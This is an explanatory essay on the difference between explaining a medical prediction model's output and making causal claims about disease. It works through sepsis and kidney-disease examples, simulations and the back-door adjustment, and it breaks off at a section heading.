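# Can an Explanation of a Model's Output Be Read as a Claim About Causes in the World?

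## Two causal questions about one prediction

A medical prediction model is a program that uses recorded data about a patient, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, to estimate how likely that patient is to have or develop a disease. Many such models combine their inputs in ways too complex for anyone to follow, so researchers have written software to show where a particular estimate came from. This field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its methods address one kind of causal question, about what made the model give a particular output. Doctors and patients mostly want to know instead what causes a disease and what would change its course. People easily confuse the two questions because their answers tend to use the same words.

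Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI Hub, a network of six British universities that studies causality in healthcare AI, describes a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis and an XAI tool that lists low blood pressure as the leading contributor. The tool analyzes only the program that produced the score, which is why the article says XAI "explains the model, not the world". A clinician will be tempted to infer that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure drop. That is plausible and, if true, a reason to hurry, but the tool's output doesn't establish it.

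The clinician's story also reverses the direction of the explanation. A "contributing factor" to sepsis should be something that leads to sepsis, but the clinician knows that blood pressure mostly depends on sepsis and reads the explanation that way. Every doctor understands blood pressure well enough to make this correction. If the factor were an unfamiliar protein in a blood test, the reader would lack the medical knowledge to correct the direction.

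Real systems come close to this case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a tool called the Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024, and MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reported the agency's first clearance of an AI system that monitors patients for sepsis continuously. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues describe the ImmunoScore in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024). They trained a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees, on 2,366 hospital visits. The model takes up to 22 recorded quantities, called features, as input. When the team computed how much each feature contributed to the scores, systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) ranked third, behind breathing rate and procalcitonin, a blood marker of infection. Low systolic pressure raised the score.

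### Changing the record and changing the patient

Write x for the list of features, f(x) for the model's output, and Y for the outcome, here whether the patient has sepsis.

| | Model-causal | World-causal |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does f(x) change when an entry in x changes? | How does Y change when something about the patient changes? |
| Example of a claim | "The low blood pressure reading raised the sepsis score." | "Sepsis lowers blood pressure." |
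| How to find out | Edit the input and run the model again | Treat patients differently and compare, or combine data with assumptions about causes |

Anyone with access to the model can check a simple model-causal claim. They can replace a systolic reading of 85 with 125, keep every other input the same, and run the model again to see how far the score falls, without changing anything about the patient.

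Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the result of such an edit a model intervention effect. For a feature Xᵢ that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define it as

P(y | Xᵢ = 1, X′ = x′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, X′ = x′),

where the model supplies both probabilities and x′ holds all the other features at their recorded values. They contrast it with an intervention in the world, written do(X = x), which sets the variable itself from outside. Their illustration is the old one about ice cream. A model trained on ice cream sales and drownings will predict more drownings when somebody types in higher sales, although ice cream drowns nobody (hot weather drives both).

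Some invented numbers show how wide the gap can get. Suppose that 30% of the patients on a ward have sepsis, and that 60% of those patients and 15% of the others have low blood pressure. Out of 1,000 patients, 180 have both sepsis and low pressure, and 105 have low pressure without sepsis, so the chance of sepsis given a low reading is 180/285, or about 63%. For a normal reading, it is 120/715, or about 17%. If a model has learned these frequencies perfectly, its prediction will rise from 17% to 63% when someone changes the entry from normal to low. But if blood pressure has no influence on who gets sepsis, giving every patient a drug that lowers it will leave the share with sepsis at 30%. In symbols, the association P(Y | X = low) is 0.63, while the result of the intervention, P(Y | do(X = low)), is 0.30.

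The answer also depends on the outcome. Dangerously low blood pressure deprives the organs of blood, so raising it with a drug may keep a septic patient alive without treating the infection. Low blood pressure is then an effect of sepsis and a cause of death. An explanation tool could list blood pressure in the same way for a model that predicts sepsis and for one that predicts death.

### How a useful feature can relate to a disease

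Researchers keep track of such cases with causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The graph represents a structural causal model, which *Position* (Karimi, 2026) defines as a set of variables, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x, so X no longer depends on its usual causes, but variables downstream of X still respond to it.

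A feature may improve a model's predictions because it causes the disease or because the disease causes it. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020) give an example of each for Alzheimer's disease in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*. The gene variant APOE ε4 is a known cause, while a high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid is a consequence of the disease, resulting from protein deposits in the brain. A model could use either as its only feature, and an explanation would show that feature raising the output. But of the two, only changing the gene variant, if that were possible, would alter the patient's risk of the disease.

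Other features neither cause the outcome nor result from it. Yellow-stained fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. Smoking is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables. A model with no data on smoking would predict lung cancer more accurately if it used finger stains. Scrubbing the fingers clean would lower the model's predicted risk but would not change the person's actual risk.

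Intermediate variables produce the opposite mistake. A salty diet raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure leads to strokes. If salt affects stroke risk only through blood pressure, diet adds no information to a model that already has the blood pressure reading, and the model may give it no weight. An explanation would then show salt as irrelevant, although eating less of it would prevent strokes.

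Selection is harder to see. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at people who share that effect can create a correlation between causes that are otherwise unrelated. Pneumonia and a broken hip both put people in hospital. Inpatients without pneumonia must be there for another reason, so they are more likely to have a broken hip than inpatients with pneumonia. A model trained on hospital records could therefore learn to predict a lower risk of pneumonia for patients with a broken hip. Selection is common in medical datasets. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that doctors refer patients for a skin biopsy only when the lesion already looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsy results isn't representative of skin lesions in general. The ImmunoScore data likewise cover only patients for whom a clinician had ordered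 a blood culture, usually because someone already suspected an infection.

A collider can also mislead readers when it is one of the model's own features. In the invented ward, half the patients take tablets for high blood pressure, which have no effect on sepsis. Among tablet-takers, 65% of those with sepsis and 25% of those without have low blood pressure; among the rest, the figures are 55% and 5%. (These average out to the 60% and 15% above.) Among patients with low pressure, 53% of the tablet-takers have sepsis, against 83% of the others, because the tablets cause many of the low readings. An accurate model will therefore give a patient with low pressure a lower score if they take the tablets, and a correct explanation will list the tablets as lowering the score. A reader who took this for a fact about the disease would wrongly conclude that blood pressure tablets protect against sepsis.

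Piccininni and colleagues state the general result that, under standard assumptions, the smallest set of variables containing all the available information about an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Statisticians call this set the Markov blanket, and here it includes the tablets.

### Diagnosis runs from effect to cause

A doctor or a model making a diagnosis mostly infers the disease from its effects, the symptoms and signs. Researchers call this anticausal prediction. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) describes brain scans this way. Alzheimer's disease alters the structure of the brain, and the altered structure produces the pattern of pixels, so the paper calls the pixels "symptoms" in the way that a tremor is a symptom of Parkinson's disease.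 The pixels cause the model's output, but they are themselves an effect of the patient's disease.

Castro and colleagues suggest testing the direction of causation by asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. An edit would not have changed a laboratory's finding of melanoma from a biopsy. If the label is the word "suspicious", which a dermatologist chose by looking at the picture, an edit could have changed it, so the image is a cause of the label, though not of cancer. Labels taken from radiology reports fall somewhere between, since the radiologist may have seen blood results as well as the scan.

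The ImmunoScore mixes several of these relations. In the hospitals that Bhargava and colleagues reserved for external validation, 151 patients had sepsis within 24 hours, and 99 of them already had it at the first evaluation. For those 99, low blood pressure was a sign of a condition already present. For the other 52, the reading came before the diagnosis, but an infection may well have been lowering the pressure by then, so the order of events does not make the reading a cause. The study also counted patients as septic if they had a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. Low blood pressure adds points on that scale, so the reading is partly an effect of the disease and partly a component of its definition. Piccininni and colleagues note that such mixtures are usual in practice.

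Bhargava and colleagues call their inputs "causally related to sepsis", which is defensible if the phrase covers effects as well as causes. The claim rests on how they chose the features, not on the contribution scores, which could not have established it. They kept measurements of the patient's biology and left out treatments and judgments that vary with each hospital's practices.

### Kinds of explanation

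A feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the features. A SHAP value is one feature's share, calculated with the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025), for example, a model estimated one intensive-care patient's risk of death at 0.84, and SHAP credited 0.31 of that to the ratio of two blood proteins, a marker of inflammation.

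A saliency map similarly marks the areas of an image that most affected the output, often as a heatmap laid over the scan.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. For example, the score would have stayed below the alarm threshold if the systolic pressure had been 105 instead of 85. This can be misread as advice about the patient. The comparison changes only the pressure and keeps every other input the same, whereas a litre of fluid that raised the pressure in a real patient would also change the heart rate and laboratory values.

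Some models, such as a short points score, a small decision tree or a weighted sum, are simple enough that a reader can see the whole rule without a second tool to reconstruct it. Even so, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) observes that the models doctors use are built to make good predictions for each patient, not to describe how the data arise.

Readability does nothing to close the gap between the two questions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports an experiment with simulated data, where the researchers knew every cause because they had written the equations themselves. They fitted a plain weighted sum and obtained

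ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅,

which accounted for 94% of the variation in Y. All five weights are about the same size. Three of the features, x₃, x₄ and x₅, do not cause Y at all, and x₄ has the largest weight of the five. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes the same thing in a simulation about energy use: fully readable models gave substantial weight to the number of personnel, which had no effect on energy and merely went along with size.

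Researchers disagree on whether an attribution supports even a claim about what caused the model's output. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) treats attribution methods as ways of varying the inputs to study their causal effect on the output. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists "Feature i caused the prediction" among statements in published papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions. CHAI Hub accepts as causal a tool called ReX, which finds the parts of an image that suffice to produce the model's classification, but warns against reading SHAP values causally. The three sources disagree only about the model, and all of them keep claims about the model separate from claims about the disease.

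### Three ways to go wrong

A faithful explanation correctly identifies what produced the model's output, whether or not the output is right. An unfaithful one might rank low blood pressure first when the procalcitonin result contributed most to the score. This is a defect in the explanation tool, and engineers can look for it by changing inputs and watching the score.

An explanation can also be faithful to a wrong output. Heavy blood loss after an accident can lower blood pressure, as sepsis can, and a model may flag sepsis for that reason. The explanation correctly lists the low pressure, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Even a good tool can give high scores to many patients without sepsis. At the external hospitals, the ImmunoScore placed 276 patients in its high-risk band, of whom 101 had sepsis and 175 did not. A high score is only a probability, so those 175 are not all strictly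 errors, but a faithful explanation of each of their scores would look much like one for a patient who did have sepsis.

The remaining mistake can happen even when the output is right and the explanation is faithful. The reader draws a conclusion about the disease that neither supports, as with the blood pressure tablets. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) includes this among the common misinterpretations of explanation methods. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends a good deal on how odd the conclusion sounds. CHAI Hub gives the example of a model that correctly classified two brain scans as showing cancer. ReX highlighted the tumour in one scan and the eyeball in the other. No doctor will infer that eyeballs cause brain tumours, so a doctor would immediately recognise the eyeball as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training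 data for reasons unrelated to the disease process. Low blood pressure would not raise the same suspicion, because doctors expect to see it in an explanation.

Published sepsis studies handle this in different ways. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026) states that its SHAP results do not establish that any feature causes sepsis. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* reports that the top-ranked features matched established markers of the disease and takes this as support for the model's biological plausibility. That modest inference is fair as long as it is not extended to causes. The match suggests that the model uses quantities doctors already trust as markers, but a good marker need not be a cause.

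Testing whether clinicians understand the explanation also doesn't help much if the test concerns only the model. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians SHAP values for real patients, and the clinicians interpreted them correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. (Watson worked for Prenosis, the company behind the ImmunoScore, at the time of the 2024 paper.) The result is impressive as an answer to the model-causal question, but a clinician could get all eight assessments right and still believe that whatever lowers the score must be good for the patient.

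## The view that an explanation describes only the model and its data

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that explanation tools can describe how a model works, and with it the patterns in its training data, but can't extract causal knowledge from a model built on correlations, however accurate it is. They support this with an older distinction from statistics and a simulation in which the explanations of an accurate model are misleading.

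### Description, prediction and explanation

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) sorts statistical modelling by purpose. Descriptive modelling summarises a dataset, predictive modelling estimates the outcome for new cases, and explanatory modelling tests a theory about causes. Shmueli therefore uses "explaining" only for causal explanation, a much stronger sense than the word has in "explainable AI". A regression, which relates an outcome to a weighted sum of other variables, can serve any of these purposes. It is descriptive if the researcher uses it only to record which variables go together.

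The purposes can conflict even when the theory is right. Let F be the true causal rule behind a disease and f the formula that a researcher fits to measurements. Someone testing a theory wants f to resemble F. Someone making predictions only wants f to give good estimates for new patients, and the average squared error of those estimates is

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂).

Here Var(Y) is the scatter in outcomes that would remain even with the right formula, bias is the systematic error from using a wrong one, and Var(f̂) is the error from estimating the formula on a limited sample. Testing a theory requires low bias, whereas prediction requires low total error, and Shmueli shows that a wrong formula sometimes has a lower total than the right one. For example, leaving out a weak cause adds a little bias but may reduce variance by more. So a prediction model can omit a cause for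 purely statistical reasons, even without confounding or selection.

Carriero and colleagues classify explanation tools as descriptive, even though the models they explain are built for prediction. Training adjusts a model to match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, using any pattern that improves the match, whether or not it reflects a cause. An explanation recovers some of those patterns, so it describes the data indirectly. In their example, asking which characteristics contribute to a model's prediction of breast cancer amounts to asking which are more common in women who have it.

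That example oversimplifies a little. A table of characteristics compares women with and without cancer on one characteristic at a time, while a model weighs all the characteristics together. A characteristic can be much more common among the patients and still contribute nothing to the prediction. "Describes the data" therefore has to mean describing what each characteristic adds given the others, and the difference matters in their own simulation.

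### A simulated hospital

Carriero and colleagues generated artificial patients from rules they had written themselves, so they knew every cause. The rules contain these arrows:

- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease
- age → admission to hospital ← kidney disease
- insulin prescription ← diabetes → kidney disease

The model diagnoses kidney disease in patients admitted to hospital, using four features: smoking status, hypertension (high blood pressure), age, and whether the patient has an insulin prescription. The dataset has no column for diabetes and contains only inpatients.

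The team trained the model on 20,000 cases using XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and tested it on another 100,000. It reached an AUROC of 0.80, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. The model was also well calibrated, meaning its risk estimates matched how often patients had the disease. By the usual standards, it is a decent diagnostic model.

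The team then computed SHAP values for all the training patients. Of the four features, insulin had the strongest association with kidney disease, and patients prescribed it got higher scores. Smoking had the least effect on the predictions. Older age lowered the predicted risk.

Smoking causes kidney disease in this simulated world, but only by causing hypertension. Once the model has the hypertension entry, smoking status adds little or nothing to the prediction, like the salty diet in the stroke example. A doctor who took the ranking for a list of causes would treat the hypertension but not advise the patient to quit. This mistake would be worst for a smoker whose blood pressure was still normal, because the explanation would show smoking as nearly irrelevant when quitting might prevent hypertension.

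The result for age is stranger because the model's risk estimate falls with age, even though older people in the simulation are more likely to have kidney disease. This reversal is due to selection, since the dataset includes only hospital patients. Age and kidney disease both make hospital admission more likely, so admission is a collider.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. In a population of 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, 50 of the younger people and 100 of the older people have kidney disease. Hospitals admit 40% of the younger people with the disease and 2% of those without it. They admit 60% of the older people with the disease and 30% of those without it. There are then 39 younger inpatients, of whom 20 (51%) have kidney disease, and 330 older inpatients, of whom 60 (18%) have it. Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have the disease in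 the whole population, but only about a third as likely among inpatients.

A doctor who believed the explanation might stop screening older people for kidney disease, although they need it most. Carriero and colleagues point out that the pattern is still real among inpatients, so age may be worth keeping in a model for use in similar hospitals. The pattern probably wouldn't hold elsewhere. A general practitioner using the same model would see risk estimates fall with age in a population where the risk rises.

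Insulin ranks high because diabetes is missing from the data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes and half of those take insulin, that kidney disease affects 30% of people with diabetes and 10% of everyone else, and that insulin has no effect on the kidneys. Without a column for diabetes, the model can only compare the 100 patients on insulin, 30% of whom have kidney disease, with the other 900, of whom 12% do. With the column, the model would fit a rate of 30% for people with diabetes whether or not they took insulin, and insulin would lose its importance. Adding the column would change the explanation without any change in the patients or the disease.

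This result is the most dangerous to act on. A doctor who stopped the insulin to protect the kidneys would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm the patient.

The simulation is effective because the model was accurate, nothing suggests that SHAP misreported it, and each result correctly describes what a feature adds in this dataset. A more accurate model or a better explanation tool would not have protected the doctor. Carriero and colleagues could trace each result to its origin because they had drawn the graph. But a real model may have hundreds of features, and for many diseases nobody knows the whole graph.

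### Readable models and the Table 2 fallacy

Carriero and colleagues argue that a model people could read directly, without SHAP, would have had the same problem as the XGBoost model. The simulated weighted sum, for example, was readable, yet it gave its largest weight to a feature with no effect on the outcome. Epidemiologists already had a name for the mistake of reading all such weights as causal effects, the Table 2 fallacy.

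*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) is named after the usual layout of a medical article. Table 1 describes the participants, and Table 2 gives regression results for the exposure under study and for age, sex and any other variables included to adjust for confounding. Readers tend to interpret every row in the same way. The paper cites a study of violence at work and the use of psychotropic drugs, which listed results for gender, age, education and income next to the result for violence without indicating that they might mean different things.

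Westreich and Greenland work through a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over the next ten years. In their example, age and smoking affect both the chance of contracting HIV and the chance of a stroke, and age also affects smoking. The researchers fit

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁·HIV + β₂·smoking + β₃·age,

where the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a rescaled probability. If there are no other common causes, β₁ measures the whole effect of HIV. But β₂ measures only part of the effect of smoking, because the regression holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking brings about by making infection more likely. For the same reason, β₃ leaves out whatever age does through smoking or HIV. All three numbers are causal effects, but they aren't comparable.

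Now suppose that some unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks the factor's only route to HIV. But the estimate for smoking is biased, since it now includes some of the factor's influence on stroke. The estimate for age is also biased, though less obviously, because age and the factor both influence smoking. Smoking is therefore a collider, and holding it fixed makes age correlate with the factor. The researchers can't solve this by dropping smoking, because they need it to get the HIV estimate right.

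Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the exposure of interest and moving the other variables to a footnote. Alternatively, researchers can fit a separate regression for each question, using all three variables to estimate the effect of HIV, smoking and age for the effect of smoking, and age alone for the effect of age. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* uses records of nearly three million Californian births to illustrate the problem, which it describes as still common in published research.

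A causal reading is usually harder to justify for a prediction model than for this regression. The researchers in the HIV example chose their variables to estimate one effect correctly, whereas developers of prediction models choose variables that are easy to obtain and improve the predictions, so there may be no row that can be read causally. Carriero and colleagues say that the necessary assumptions typically hold for at most one variable, even if the developers used causal knowledge to build a model that estimates the effect of a particular treatment. This claim is slightly stronger than what Westreich and Greenland show, since without the unmeasured factor all three of their coefficients are causal effects of some kind. But readers couldn't tell this from the table, because they need the causal graph to know which coefficients are causal and what each one measures.

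### Checking a model by plausibility

Doctors and developers also use explanations to judge the model itself, and they trust it more if the leading features and their directions agree with medical knowledge. Carriero and colleagues think explanations are poorly suited to this. Their age result looks like an error to anyone who knows about kidney disease, yet it helps the model make correct predictions for inpatients. A surprising direction therefore doesn't show that a model is faulty.

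Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend plausibility checks in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, published in the same journal, *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*. They want developers to be able to discard a clinically implausible model before running clinical trials, which are slow and expensive. They also think explanations can be useful for individual patients when the features have a clear meaning. Knowing that body mass index and glucose drove a score may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the score is sensible, whereas a highlighted patch of a scan doesn't show what the model detected there. They don't claim that explanations reveal the causes of disease, and they say an explanation has a causal interpretation only if the model is causal. They therefore differ from Carriero and colleagues mainly over what an odd explanation implies about the model.

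The kidney model is a difficult case for them. A developer applying their rule would see the risk falling with age and might throw away a model that works well for its intended patients. The check can also miss a real weakness. Few doctors would object to the high rank of insulin, since they know that diabetes damages the kidneys and would infer diabetes from insulin use. But the model has no variable for diabetes. In the invented figures above, patients with diabetes who don't take insulin have a 30% risk of kidney disease, but the model gives them a 12% risk, the same as everyone else who doesn't take it.

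Still, the eyeball that ReX highlighted in a brain scan did reveal a fault, and developers shouldn't ignore such findings. Carriero and colleagues say only that an unexpected correlation isn't *necessarily* a sign of malfunction. To find out whether it is, developers have to look beyond the explanation, at how patients entered the dataset, what nobody recorded, and how the model performs on patients from elsewhere. For the kidney model, this would show that the age pattern depends on hospital admission, so a hospital could keep the model but a general practice shouldn't adopt it. Plausibility checks are useful if a surprise leads to that kind of inquiry, but they are much less reliable as a pass-or-fail test.

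### How far the view holds

The simulated kidney model is enough to refute the general rule that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can be read causally. But Carriero and colleagues deliberately included an intermediate variable, a collider and a confounder in their graph, so the misleading results for three of the four features don't show how often real explanations mislead. The fourth feature, hypertension, was a cause.

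Reviews of published research give some idea of how often people draw the mistaken inference. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. In 14 (30%) of the 47 prediction studies, researchers interpreted predictors as causes, often by suggesting that patients change the modifiable ones. One study that presented a risk score for dementia described a high body mass index as having some protective effect. With only 47 studies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, and the review covers prediction research in general, not explanation tools.

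In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, a tool that approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simple formula. About 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data, for instance about what makes hotel guests satisfied. Some of these papers made no causal claim and reported only that customers with certain characteristics are more likely to leave, which could be true whatever the cause. In medicine, many models come with no explanation that could be misread. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 AI studies of that disease, found that only 16 reported any explanation method.

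The claim that explanations describe the data also holds only under some conditions. If the model fits badly, its explanation will describe its errors. If the explanation is unfaithful, it may not even describe the model. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that tools such as SHAP give up some accuracy to be understandable, and may hide the complex patterns that the model was chosen to capture. The tools also give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

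An explanation may misdescribe the world even when it is faithful to a good model. Wang and colleagues simulated data from known equations and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each feature's effect and the order of importance. The tools often looked accurate on average, but some explanations were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Explanations of inaccurate models were unreliable. Of the data's properties, correlation between features harmed the explanations most. Part of the problem was the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models rely on different features.

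Creatinine and cystatin C are blood tests that track how well the kidneys filter. One model might rely mostly on creatinine and another, equally accurate, mostly on cystatin C. A faithful explanation of either model would describe that model correctly, but it would make one test look more informative than the other when the two are nearly interchangeable in the data. So an explanation of a model is a less reliable guide to its data than Carriero and colleagues suggest.

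Wang and colleagues propose training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations as a check. In their simulations, explanations that agreed more tended to be more correct, especially about the order of importance. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation describes more than one particular model, but it would not have exposed the problems in the kidney simulation. Any accurate model trained on those inpatients without a column for diabetes would tend to rank insulin high and predict lower risk at older ages. The explanations would therefore agree even though a causal reading of them would be wrong.

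On this view, explanations can still be useful in medical research. Shmueli counts the discovery of possible causal mechanisms among the scientific uses of predictive modelling, and both Carriero and colleagues and Wang and colleagues accept explanations as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder disease, treats one SHAP finding as such a hypothesis. The SHAP analysis identified low blood potassium or sodium as an important predictor, present in 87.7% of patients with the gangrenous form and 48.1% of the others. The review does not present this as a newly discovered risk factor, because sicker patients may have lower levels, or the difference may come from treatment, one hospital's measurement practices, or blood samples taken after the disease had begun.

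## The view that an explanation can inform about disease under stated conditions

Several statisticians and philosophers agree with Carriero and colleagues that an explanation can't establish a cause by itself, but they think it can contribute to a causal conclusion, and they try to specify what else that conclusion needs. In the gallbladder review, for example, the low potassium finding might support a claim about the disease if researchers could use medical knowledge or an experiment to rule out other reasons for it.

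### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

The most exact result concerns the partial dependence plot, a graph of how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for a treatment, an analyst takes the records of all the patients, changes every treatment entry to "treated", leaves the other entries alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this with every entry set to "untreated". If X is the feature of interest and Z stands for all the others, the plot shows

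PD(x) = Σ f(x, z) P(z),

where the sum runs over every combination z of the other features and P(z) is the share of patients who have that combination.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this matches a formula from causal inference. Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment (1993) gives the average outcome after an intervention, calculated from data that nobody collected in an experiment:

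E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] P(z).

Here E means an average. The right-hand sides are identical if the model's output f(x, z) equals E[Y | X = x, Z = z], the true average outcome for patients with those features. Many training methods are designed to estimate this quantity.

Pearl's formula holds if Z satisfies the back-door criterion, which requires that Z contain no effects of X and block every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path starts with an arrow into X and usually runs through a common cause of X and Y.

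The reasoning behind the formula is short. The average outcome after an intervention is the average within each group of similar patients, weighted by the size of the group:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | do(x), z] P(z | do(x)).

If Z contains no effects of X, setting X doesn't move anyone from one group to another, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). If Z blocks the back-door paths, then within a group the patients who had X = x have the same average outcome as the whole group would if everyone in it had X = x, that is, E[Y | do(x), z] = E[Y | x, z]. Putting these two equalities into the sum gives Pearl's formula.

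In an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, half are severely ill, and doctors give a treatment mainly to those patients.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) |
| Severe | 120 of 400 die (30%) | 40 of 100 die (40%) |
| All | 125 of 500 die (25%) | 80 of 500 die (16%) |

Suppose a model has treatment and severity as features and has learned the four death rates in the first two rows. Its partial dependence plot weights mild and severe patients equally because each group makes up half of the hospital's patients. The plot shows a risk of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% without treatment and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5% with it. If severity is the only confounder, these are the death rates the hospital would have if it treated nobody and if it treated everybody.

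If severity is removed from the data, the best possible model gives treated patients a risk of 25% and untreated patients a risk of 16%. The treatment then appears to raise risk by nine percentage points, when it actually lowers it by seven and a half. This model is correct about the average patient in each group, and its plot describes the model accurately. The sign of the effect flips because 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated patients.

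### What the data can check and what they can't

*Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"* (Zhao, 2024) separates "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". The most important assumption is that nothing unrecorded affects both X and the result. This holds automatically for the machine, because its output depends only on the features. For the world, a causal reading of the plot requires all of the following.

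| Condition | In the invented hospital | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output matches the average outcome for each combination of features | The model has learned all four death rates | Data: compare outputs with outcomes in new patients |
| Overlap: every kind of patient occurs at every value of X | Some mild patients get the treatment and some severe ones don't | Data: count them |
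| The other features block every back-door path | Nothing except severity affects both treatment and death | Medical knowledge |
| The other features include no effects of X | Doctors judged severity before treating | Medical knowledge, helped by the times of the records |
| Consistency: a recorded value means the same thing as the intervention | "Treated" means the drug and dose that doctors would now give | Medical knowledge |

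Even the match between output and outcome can be hard to check. Suppose a model ignores treatment and predicts a 9% risk for every mild patient and 32% for every severe one. Those are the correct averages for the two groups, and the model's AUROC is 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the model that has learned all four rates. The two are almost equally good by the usual measures, yet the first model's plot for treatment would be flat. Developers would discover the problem only by checking treated and untreated patients separately. Zhao and Hastie found a similar problem with data on cars, where three kinds of model disagreed about whether fuel economy rises or falls with acceleration when the other features are held fixed.

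Overlap matters because the plot requires outputs for every combination. If no mild patient had ever received the treatment, the model would still produce a number for treated mild patients, but no data would support it.

The data can't show whether Z blocks every back-door path. In the hospital example without a severity column, 125 of 500 treated patients and 80 of 500 untreated patients died. Those figures could arise because the treatment is harmful or because doctors give it to sicker people. Adding as many features as possible is not a safe remedy. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph in which one of the features is a collider, and including it without a further variable opens a previously closed path.

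Even in a randomised trial, a partial dependence plot can miss a treatment's effect if the model's other features include things the treatment changes. Suppose doctors assign a treatment by coin toss and it works only by clearing an infection. The infection clears by day three in 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Of those whose infection clears, 10% die, and of the others, 30% die. The treatment therefore lowers the death rate from 22% to 16%. But if the model also has a feature for whether the infection had cleared by day three, knowing the treatment doesn't improve its predictions, and the partial dependence plot shows 19% with or without treatment. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) states the general result that a partial dependence plot shows a natural direct effect on the model's output, meaning the effect of changing one feature while all the others keep the values they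 had before the change. Doctors usually want the total effect, which includes whatever the treatment does through those other features.

In real data, an outcome can rise with a feature even though a model's predictions fall with it once the other features are held fixed. Zhao and Hastie looked at house prices in 506 areas of Boston, where houses far from the main employment centres cost more. When they held the other features fixed, the model's price estimates fell with distance. They suggest that people will pay to live near the centre but that central districts also tend to have more crime, which lowers prices.

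In diagnosis, the criterion rules out a causal reading of the plot for any sign of the disease, whatever other features the model includes. If sepsis lowers blood pressure, for example, the arrow from sepsis to blood pressure is itself a back-door path, and it has no variable in the middle that could block it.

The back-door reading is therefore most plausible for a treatment or exposure that comes before the outcome, in a dataset that records the reasons people received it. Researchers have to make the case again for each feature, as the Table 2 fallacy shows. Zhao and Hastie say that the causal assumptions in all their examples rest on subjective judgment, and that plots like theirs should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. When one of their plots showed house prices dropping above a certain level of air pollution, they left open whether pollution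 caused the drop or some confounding remained.

### Learning about associations from a whole model

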